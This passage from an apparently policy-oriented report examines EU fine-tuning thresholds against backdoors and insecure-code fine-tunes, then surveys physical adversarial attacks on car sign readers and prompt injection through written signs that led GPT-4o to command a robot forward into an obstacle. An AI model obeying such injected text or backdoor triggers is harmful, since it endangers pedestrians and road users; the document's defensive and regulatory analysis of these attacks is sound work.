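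$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Their model had $N = 7 \times 10^9$ parameters. If we assume the 2,000 examples averaged 500 tokens, then $D = 10^6$ and one pass over the data took about $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. The lower of the two fixed thresholds is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, nearly 800,000 times as much. Yet this fine-tune made the model write insecure code in most of its answers. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoors would also have fallen far below that threshold.

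The threshold is easy to check and spares a dental practice that adapts a chatbot from writing a provider's paperwork, but it was never meant to test security. For an ordinary model, crossing it would add duties about documentation and copyright, which would not have caught the insecure code. The gap matters more for a systemic-risk model. The European Commission gives full duties to those who make the largest modifications because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. That suggests the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is doubtful when training on a few hundred examples can alter a model's behaviour without changing its general test scores. The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still decide that a small fine-tune had made a significant change, but a deployer reading the guidelines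 would not expect this.

The threshold does not cover retrieval or memory. A company that gives an assistant a lasting memory or connects it to a public wiki does no training, but may expose the assistant to far more attackers than fine-tuning would.

Article 25 can also move duties to a party that has gained no technical control. An employer that uses an unmodified general chatbot to score job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, although it can't inspect the training data or change the model's parameters. This is reasonable because the employer chose the sensitive use and the chatbot's developer may not know about it. The developer's duty to share documents and access partly makes up for the employer's lack of control. But if the developer's terms clearly rule out high-risk uses, the employer must meet its duties without that help, so its safest course is to choose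 another product.

Hosted fine-tuning divides control between the deployer, who supplies the examples, and the host, which runs the training and keeps the resulting parameters. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that control of the parameters may be important in deciding which of them modified the model. That points to the host, which can scan the fine-tuned model for backdoors and withdraw it. But the deployer chose the examples and is more likely to know whether the bank details in them are correct.

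A rule based on control would make each company responsible for the data it added and require it to test the model again afterwards, however little computation it used. The guidelines already limit most modifiers' duties to their own changes, so the same limit could apply below the threshold. For a small deployer, this might mean recording where its examples came from and rerunning a fixed set of security tests, which is much less work than documenting a whole model.

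## Manipulated signs and objects on public roads

The companies that build and operate an automated car don't control what its camera films on a public road. Cities put up signs, shops put up advertisements, and anyone with a sticker can alter either. An attacker can therefore manipulate the camera's input without touching the car, by altering something it will pass.

A taxi firm can choose the districts its cars serve but, unlike the owner of a locked factory, it can't control who walks past the camera carrying a poster. The car can't check who put up a sign, because a sign has no login or sender's address. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that software receives a genuine warning and an attacker's message in the same form, as pixels.

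Unlike the sender of an email, the attacker has to place an object everywhere he wants the attack to work. With that object he can try to hide a real sign, make the software report a sign that isn't there, or make it mistake one sign for another.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed limit sign. The altered stop sign has since become a standard example. A camera may not pick up changes as faint as those Lohn made to his photograph, and a sign looks different as a car approaches it. The researchers therefore photographed signs from many distances and angles, varied the brightness and framing by computer, and searched for one pattern that worked in all the images. They confined the pattern to patches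 resembling graffiti and to colours a printer can reproduce.

The researchers tested the signs on two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. The table gives the share of pictures for which the classifier output the speed limit they had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Still pictures | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
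| Printed poster of a subtly altered sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers took the still pictures at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the moving tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and used every tenth frame of the video.

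The tests did not involve an automated car. The researchers also had full access to the classifiers when they designed the stickers, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the rates for the black and white stickers fell to 70% and 60%. A car needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene before the sign can be classified.

Critics raised this difference immediately. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the altered stop signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. The title of an earlier paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), states the same result. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had meant to study classifiers, and that an improved version of their method did work on a detector. Later researchers routinely attacked detectors, but many still did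 not test a vehicle. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports attacks on several recognition models using signs printed on A4 paper, which were much smaller than real ones.

### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found only two earlier studies that had tried such attacks on a commercial car, each on a single model. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They withheld the models' names but listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

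The researchers chose the three published methods most likely to work on an unfamiliar system, all designed to hide a sign. One was a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. Since the cars' software is secret, the researchers designed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. This gave six altered versions of each sign. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one recognised both), so there were 30 combinations of car and altered sign to test.

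They set up the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed to know about it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Successful attacks | Stored a sign after it disappeared |
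|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from car C2 in all three runs. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one model to another.

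One popular car, C2, has a serious weakness that the average does not show. One version of Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the stop sign from it every time, although the method had carried over only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The method with the best published record, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car that they did not identify. Results on one car therefore seem to be poor predictors of results on another. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the carmakers.

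Three runs can't rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. This probably didn't happen in many of the 28 combinations, but it could have happened in a few. The researchers also estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, based on one model from each of four brands.

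### How a car stores a sign

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was gone. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove on, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, and cleared it only after passing the spot where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking, which links the same object across video frames, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it disappears from view.

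This design makes practical sense, because a driver still has to stop at a stop sign when a lorry blocks the view of it. Since the car stores a sign after one detection, an attacker can plant a false sign by fooling the detector once, but to hide a real sign he has to defeat the detector at every moment when it could otherwise register the sign.

Researchers had usually averaged the attack success rate over all the pictures taken on the approach. If an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, its average is 50%. An attack that hides a sign would then always fail, because the car would store the sign while still far away, but a false sign with the same average would always succeed.

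Wang and colleagues proposed two measures that take storage into account, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for false signs, which they call appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

$$\text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

- $d$ is the distance from which the software can normally detect the sign, and $n$ is the number of equal stretches into which the researchers divide it.
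- $f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}$ and $f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}$ are the shares of pictures in stretch $i$ in which the hiding attack or the false sign works.
- $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign.

The car travels a distance $vt$ in the time it needs to store a sign, so it has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to store one on the way. Each stretch contains $m/n$ of those chances, so $m/n$ is the exponent in both formulas. If an attack works equally well at every distance, with probability $x$, the formulas reduce to $x^m$ for hiding a sign and $1-(1-x)^m$ for a false sign.

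Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides a sign with a 90% chance of working at each moment has a $0.9^{10}$ (about 35%) chance of working at all ten. A false sign with a 10% chance of working at each moment has a $1-0.9^{10}$ (about 65%) chance of working at least once. Ten moments would be realistic for a car that detects signs from 30 metres, travels at 30 mph and needs 0.22 seconds to store a sign.

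Successive pictures of the same sign look much alike, so an attack's results in them are not independent. If the results were perfectly linked, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent results. Such calculations are better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one will work.

The formulas also suggest that slow driving on the parking roof favoured the cars. At 5 mph, the same car would have 60 moments instead of ten, and the hiding attack's chance of success would fall from 35% to about 0.2%. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore be more likely to succeed at normal speeds.

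Wang and colleagues applied their measure to attacks on publicly available detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times. The three hiding methods, designed with full access to the detector, had average success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% per picture. Accounting for storage reduced these rates to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. For attacks moved to other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to what the researchers had seen on the roof.

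Storage can't fully explain why attacks failed on the roof, though. C1 resisted all six attacks without storing signs, and C2, the only car that an attack fooled, did store them. The cars' detectors may differ from the public ones in ways that outsiders can't examine. Digital maps of stop sign locations probably don't explain the failures, because no map would show the signs on the roof.

### False signs on commercial systems

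Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, although their analysis had identified these as the easier attack. They assessed only one method for both creating false signs and hiding real ones. Allowing for storage, its success rates with full access to the detector were 87.6% for false signs and 45.1% for hiding. On other detectors, they were 64.2% and 12.4%. The averages per picture had suggested that hiding was easier.

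A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did test false signs on commercial systems. It used an image generator to make patterns that look like advertising logos or street art but that sign-reading software classifies as a stop sign or a speed limit. The patterns had an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across varied distances, angles and lighting. On the sign-reading systems of two leading car brands, the rate was 97%.

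The two studies used different attacks and may have used different cars, and the newer attack might also be better designed, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't establish that false signs are about 15 times as effective. Still, the result is what one would expect from the storage formulas, and it means carmakers can't take comfort in the failed hiding attacks. The studies are not fully independent, since two researchers worked on both.

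Ma and colleagues also examined how a false stop sign would affect a moving vehicle. They used a simulation platform rather than either brand's cars, and their patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run. Whether a commercial car would brake, warn the driver or do nothing depends on how the carmaker connected the sign reader to the controls. In many cars the sign reader only informs the driver, who can see that there is no stop sign.

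### Signs with written commands

The attacks described so far use patterns that people don't recognise as instructions. Some experimental robots and vehicles now use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and reply in text, and an attacker can give these models instructions in plain words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) put readable signs into a scene to make such a model issue the wrong command. This is indirect prompt injection, with the instructions placed on a street sign instead of in an email.

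Their driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then has it choose an action. In one case, the right action was to brake for pedestrians on a crossing, and the sign was meant to make the car move off or turn. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the attack success rate was 81.8%. In another test, which used simulated pictures, a drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was meant to direct it to a crowded one. The success rate there was 72.8%. The researchers measured both rates on pictures they had used to design the signs, but the signs did almost as well on new pictures.

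The researchers also printed their signs and showed them to a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for an obstacle. The table shows how often the model issued the command the attacker wanted. The first two rows are for new pictures, and the others are for the robot. InternVL is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
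|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, still pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing, simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without a sign, so the raw figures overstate the attack's effect. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make this attack easier unless the developer also trains the model to judge when to obey the text it reads.

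In one robot test, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing test, well-chosen words in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time.

These results do not establish a risk to commercial cars. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and the researchers did not test any carmaker's software. The driving test added signs digitally to still photographs, so the model never received a second, closer view of the scene. The success rate measures the model's commands, and a commercial car may also have radar or automatic braking that doesn't depend on reading text. The attacker could query the model beforehand and knew its standing instructions, which would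 be harder with a carmaker's private system. The results apply more directly to drones and robots whose owners connect them to an off-the-shelf model, which Burbano and colleagues say some commercial drone controllers allow.

A model that ignored all writing would be safe from these signs but useless on a road. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign reading "turn right", which might direct a car around a roadblock, point to a car park irrelevant to the journey, or send the car off a cliff. The seven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both ignored useful signs and obeyed harmful ones. Six existing defences blocked too many useful signs.

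Burbano and colleagues' own defence separates the part of the system that reads the scene from the part that decides what to do, and assesses how much to trust each sign. It kept over 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The main tests covered picture editing and household robots, so the 3% is not an estimate for cars. Making a car accept only authenticated signs would also be difficult. They note that this could work in a home, where the set of trusted people is small, but a car on a public street may have to obey a road worker it cannot identify.

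### Why not just remove the sign?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to the whole line of research on the grounds that somebody who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a specially designed sticker may fail on the particular software in the car.

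They added that carmakers have to deal with the problem even without attackers. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack signs they should have, and shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that is safe only when it reads every sign correctly is therefore not safe. They also doubted the value of making a sign reader resist faint alterations if it then misreads unaltered signs more often, as is common with adversarial training.

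One reply is that a missing sign attracts attention, and someone is likely to report it because it affects human drivers too. A sticker that misleads only software doesn't stop human drivers from obeying the sign, so it may stay up for weeks. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti because most people ignore graffiti. Gilmer and colleagues conceded that a subtle attack might be easier to deny and take longer to detect, but they knew of no realistic case in which the attacker needed the change to be invisible.

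Another reply is that one pattern could affect many cars. Ma and colleagues point out that their patterns need not go on a traffic sign. An attacker could put one on a billboard, the back of a van or his own clothes, where an inspection of the city's signs would never find it. A van can also carry the pattern past thousands of cars, and all cars with the same software may share the weakness. But the results from the parking roof suggest that a pattern designed for one make of car will often fail on another.

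The objection is weakest for false signs, because an attacker can't create a sign by removing one. Knocking over a stop sign will not make a car brake on a motorway, but a pattern that the software reads as a 5 km/h limit might, and the car behind could run into it. An attacker could instead put up an ordinary counterfeit sign, which again takes no expertise. The main advantage of a disguised pattern is that other drivers and the police would not recognise it as a sign.

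The objection is therefore strong for hiding attacks. They are harder than researchers once thought, covering the sign with a bag has the same effect, and a car that can cope with a missing sign can cope with a hidden one. The objection is weaker for disguised false signs, which need to work only once and may go unreported. A carmaker can still respond to these without knowing how the attacker made the pattern. It can program the car to treat any out-of-place sign, such as a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, as possibly false, and to slow down gently while it checks for other evidence.

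### Testing the whole vehicle

Nearly all of the published attack success rates describe one component, and the component differs from study to study.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as success | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Classifiers, on pictures cropped by hand | A wrong label | Finding the sign, storage, driving |
| Wang and colleagues | Sign readers in commercial cars | No sign on the display | Braking and steering, road speeds, false signs |
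| Ma and colleagues | Sign readers in commercial cars; a simulator | A false sign; a simulated emergency stop | The real cars' braking |
| Burbano and colleagues | Vision-language models, with pictures and a small robot | A wrong command | Commercial software and its safety systems |

No fixed adjustment converts a result for a component into a result for a car. Testing only the detector overstated the success of hiding attacks and understated that of false signs. It also made one refinement to the design of false signs look more valuable than it was. The refinement raised the average success rate per picture from under 70% to over 80%, but only from 98.2% to 100% once Wang and colleagues allowed for storage. C2's stop sign reader was also more vulnerable than the public detectors, which no test on those detectors could have revealed.

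Defences have to face the same arithmetic. As Wang and colleagues observe, a defence against hiding needs to work at only one moment on the approach, while a defence against false signs needs to work at all of them. Suppose a carmaker responds to false signs by having the car store a sign only after detecting it at three of the ten moments in the earlier example. The probabilities become:

| Rule for storing a sign | Hiding attack, 90% at each moment | False sign, 10% at each moment |
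|---|---|---|
| One detection | 35% | 65% |
| Three detections | 93% | 7% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates the false signs, but almost every hiding attack still succeeds. Which rule is safer depends on the rest of the car. If the car detects crossing traffic and slows down at every junction, it can miss a stop sign without crashing, and the stricter rule is the better choice. If it relies on detecting the sign in order to stop, the looser rule may be better despite the false alarms.

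A useful test would therefore put the complete car on a closed track at normal speeds, with its maps, radar and braking switched on, and record whether it stops, how hard it brakes and how close it comes to other vehicles. The test would include hidden signs, false signs and untouched ones, so that a carmaker could not pass by having the car ignore signs. Independent researchers can do only part of this. Three runs with each of 14 signs took Wang and colleagues more than two hours per car, and 30 runs would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed in that time. They also couldn't inspect the software to learn why an attack had failed. The carmaker has the track, the cars and the software, and it can repeat the test after every update.

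## Who must protect vehicles from manipulated roads

Four parties can do something about a manipulated road: the manufacturer, whoever operates or drives the car, the road authority, and the person who tampers with the road. Each has powers that the others lack. A manufacturer, for example, can test its cars on a track after every software update, but it can't send someone to remove a sticker from a sign in a distant city. Each party can therefore argue that another was better placed to prevent a crash.

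### What each party can do

The manufacturer decides how much one camera reading can change the car's behaviour. For example, it can have the car compare the speed limit on a sign with the one in a stored map and obey the lower of the two. The table applies this rule to a road that the map lists as 35 mph.

| What happened to the sign | Camera reads | Car obeys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered it to look like 85 | 85 | 35 | The attack fails |
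| Roadworks lowered the limit to 25 | 25 | 25 | Correct |
| The city raised the limit to 45 | 45 | 35 | Slow until somebody updates the map |
| Somebody put up a false 5 mph sign | 5 | 5 | The attack works |

The rule prevents false increases but not false reductions. The car can make false reductions less dangerous by slowing gradually. A map that lists stop signs lets the car stop when a sticker hides the sign, and radar can detect crossing traffic even if the camera misreads the sign.

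The manufacturer also sets the operational design domain. It can exclude snow, motorways or unmapped streets, because the car or its operator can recognise and avoid those conditions. Excluding altered signs wouldn't be useful, since a car that misreads one doesn't detect that it has left its domain. A narrow domain can still limit the harm, for example by keeping the car to slow streets. When the car detects a conflict between its sources of information, it can stop somewhere safe, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition.

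A fleet operator chooses where to run its cars within the domain. After one car reports a strange sign, the operator can keep the others off that street. A private car may have a driver who can brake, but only if they are paying attention to the road.

The road authority can inspect, clean and replace signs, though usually not quickly. Suppose a city inspects each sign once a year and somebody alters one on a random day. If nobody reports the alteration, it stays up for six months on average. A fleet whose cars pass the sign 20 times a day would pass the altered version about 3,650 times before the city inspected it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the fleet is better placed to find altered signs, which only the city can repair.

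The person who tampers with a sign could protect vehicles most simply, by leaving it alone. The other three can influence that choice only by threatening to catch that person.

### McAfee's tape and Mobileye's reply

In February 2020, the security company McAfee published 18 months of research on systems that read road signs. Its researchers first designed four stickers to fool their own classifier. The stickers also fooled the cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, so the researchers removed them one at a time until only a two-inch strip of black tape remained. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera then read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control started to accelerate towards that speed before the driver braked. This happened only when the driver had turned on cruise control by double-tapping a lever.

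Mobileye, which made the camera, replied that the tape could fool human drivers too, and that the company had designed this system to assist a driver. It added that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other data, such as crowdsourced maps (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*).

The comparison with human drivers is weak even if they also misread the sign. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* says that McAfee looked for changes that would leave the sign easy for a human to read as 35. Mind Matters' *McAfee* (2020) accepts Mobileye's point about misreading but questions whether a driver would speed up to 85 just because a sign seemed to allow it. Most drivers would not do so on a street with driveways and parked cars. The difference matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 85 mph needs nearly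 six times as far to brake as one at 35.

Mobileye's point about driver assistance was fair for the cars McAfee tested. It does not apply to driverless cars, and Mobileye did not claim that it did. Mobileye conceded with its promise about maps that the manufacturer of a driverless car must supply the check that the driver used to provide. But the map can also be wrong if cars build it from their own cameras and many of them misread the same taped sign.

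McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the flaw in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced a plan to fix the cars already on the road. A newer Mobileye camera resisted the tape, though McAfee called its testing very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. Newer cars resisted most of the hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, but not the false signs that Ma and colleagues later tested.

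### Keen Lab's road stickers and Tesla's reply

Tencent Keen Security Lab, part of a Chinese technology company, altered the road surface instead of a sign. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road misled Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, about the lane's position, and the car moved into the oncoming lane.

Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also told the researchers that their report did not qualify for its bug bounty, the reward it pays for reported security flaws. Tesla had some support from experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*,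 who considered the trick outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

Tesla's answer depends entirely on the driver. It gives no reason why a car without one would not cross into oncoming traffic. It also assumes that a driver who has watched the car steer itself for an hour will react within a second or two. Keen Lab argued that a car on an open road has to recognise that it is entering the opposite lane. That would be a better defence than making the lane detector immune to stickers, because it would also work when roadworks leave misleading paint.

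Mobileye argued differently in another dispute, after researchers used a drone with a projector to display a false road sign. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that the company insisted the test had revealed no flaw and refused to call it spoofing, a term it reserved for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. This defence relied on humans not being fooled, whereas Mobileye had defended its cameras in the tape case on the grounds that humans might be, so together the two arguments excuse most of what an attacker could do to a sign.

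Neither argument covers what the car should do next, which is what matters when there is no driver. A projected sign that every pedestrian would recognize as fake is still dangerous if the car brakes hard for it.

### Robotaxis and traffic cones

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped, switched on its hazard lights and stayed there until somebody removed the cone. The activists' group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed the expansion of two driverless taxi services, Cruise and Waymo.

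The software correctly detected the activists' cone as an object that should not be there, and the car did what its designers considered safe. A human driver could have removed the cone in a few seconds, but the car was empty, so it blocked the street until a passer-by or somebody sent by the operator removed it.

A safe stop therefore protects the people near the car but also gives strangers a way to disable it. This complicates the advice to stop whenever the evidence conflicts, because one person putting stickers on signs could make a fleet block a district's roads, even to ambulances. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by having the car pull over instead of stopping in its lane, and the operator can have remote staff check the cameras and clear the car to continue.

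Later disruptions in California were harder to prevent through vehicle design. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several Waymo cars, and the company suspended its service in the area. Better perception would not have helped, so protection depended on the police and on Waymo withdrawing its cars. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but some cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that cars were left waiting at junctions. Nobody had tampered with the lights, but anyone able to switch them off would have caused the same delays.

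Such weaknesses affect more people as fleets grow. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than double the previous figure. It also cites a forecast of 700,000 to three million worldwide by 2035.

### Which engineering standard covers a sticker

Engineers who want to know how to deal with an altered sign have three standards to consult.

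| Standard | What it deals with | How it applies to a sticker on a sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a function that works as designed but not well enough | Covers a sign reader that fails on dirt or graffiti, but excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Can cover it as a threat to the sign reader, although the attacker touches no electronics |
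| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in vehicles | Covers wrong outputs from the model, whatever the input that causes them |

Under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a dirty sign, that could lead to dangerous behaviour. They then estimate the risk and improve the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Read strictly, this method does not cover deliberate attacks, so it applies to tape that the wind blew onto a sign but not to tape that somebody stuck there to cause a crash.

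Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what needs protecting, work out how an attacker could damage it, and rate each attack by its harm and feasibility. Putting tape on a road sign would rate as highly feasible because it needs no special equipment, expertise or access to the car. But an engineer who thinks of cybersecurity as protecting networks and software may never consider that attack.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety work to the AI component and should prompt engineers to test how a model responds to unusual inputs. It does not specify how many altered signs a car must withstand. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

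So a careful company could close any gap the standards leave, but each standard lets a careless one assume that another team is responsible. The two teams would also estimate the risk differently. Safety engineers can count how often graffiti occurs, but Qi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can trigger a rare fault on purpose. The simplest remedy is for both teams to share one set of tests with altered, missing and false signs, and for the security team to choose the worst cases.

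### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which has applied since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that adopt it, including the EU's members. A manufacturer must run a management system that identifies and treats cyber risks over the vehicle's life, and show that it applied the system to the type of car it wants approved. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so, as with ISO/SAE 21434, it is unclear whether it covers attacks that use tape. National authorities could interpret it differently. Under guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, an authority shares its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, so that others can comment.

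The UN rules on automated driving systems matter more for manipulated roads because they cover the car's driving, whatever causes an error. UN members adopted them on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and monitor performance after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

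A manufacturer can leave a hazard out of its safety case only if it can defend the omission. That would be difficult for altered signs, because researchers have been publishing attacks that use them since 2017. But the approach sets no pass mark for altered signs, so assessors have a lot of discretion, and two authorities might accept very different arguments.

The rules exist in two versions with the same technical content:

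- **The UN Regulation** belongs to a 1958 agreement under which members accept one another's approvals. According to the United Nations (2026), its secretary-general received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless enough members object. This fits the January 2027 date that an official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, though Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules within about a month.
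- **The Global Technical Regulation** belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the members present established it by consensus, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining.

The second version does not bind American carmakers by itself. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, and must report its reasons if it finds that it cannot. NHTSA can order recalls of unsafe cars, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. Neither version covers the kind of driver assistance that McAfee and Keen Lab tested, so Tesla's and Mobileye's arguments about an attentive driver still apply to those cars.

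The European Union already had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. The European Commission (2026) amended the rules in March to add specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer, responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, and requires a licensed operator to oversee journeys that have no responsible person on board. The safety principles under the Act must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

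American states decide who may drive on their roads, and some require permits for driverless cars. California requires one permit to deploy the cars and another to carry passengers. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must therefore answer first for a missed stop sign, even if somebody had covered the sign with stickers.

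Road authorities have lighter duties towards machines. The December 2023 edition of the US manual on traffic signs and markings added a Part 5 on automated vehicles. It advises authorities to make signs and markings uniform and easy for cameras to detect, for example with wider lane lines and electronic signs that don't flicker on video. This should make accidental misreadings rarer. Part 5 does not direct sign crews to look for patterns that affect only software, and such a direction would be hard to follow because nobody could give the crews a list of those patterns.

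### Prosecuting the person who tampers

Existing law covers most crude tampering. California's Vehicle Code forbids defacing an official traffic sign or attaching anything to it without authority, so putting Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on a sign on a public street would be an offence whether or not a car misread the sign. The code also forbids unofficial signs that imitate official ones.

Disguised patterns fit the law less well. One of Ma and colleagues' patterns could hang in a shop window and look like a logo to people, while sign-recognition software classifies it as a stop sign. It is doubtful whether such a pattern "imitates" a stop sign in the law's sense. English law has a similar difficulty. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to put something on a road or interfere with traffic equipment, but only where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.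 The danger of a few grey squares on a sign may be obvious only to someone who knows how the software works.

Computer crime law might fill this gap. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered whether putting stickers on a stop sign could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Prosecutors could argue that the stickers transmit code that damages the car, which counts as a computer. But much of the law depends on whether somebody accessed or damaged a computer, and the person with the stickers never touches one. They thought it far from clear that courts would decide such cases consistently. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access, but that decision did not concern the argument about transmitting code.

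Prosecutors also have to find the culprit, who may have left the scene months before the crash. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended building AI systems so that investigators can later work out what happened. The data recorders in the UN rules should help if they keep the images as well as the car's speed and steering. Images from earlier trips would help more, since they might show when the sticker appeared, and only the manufacturer or the fleet operator could have kept them.

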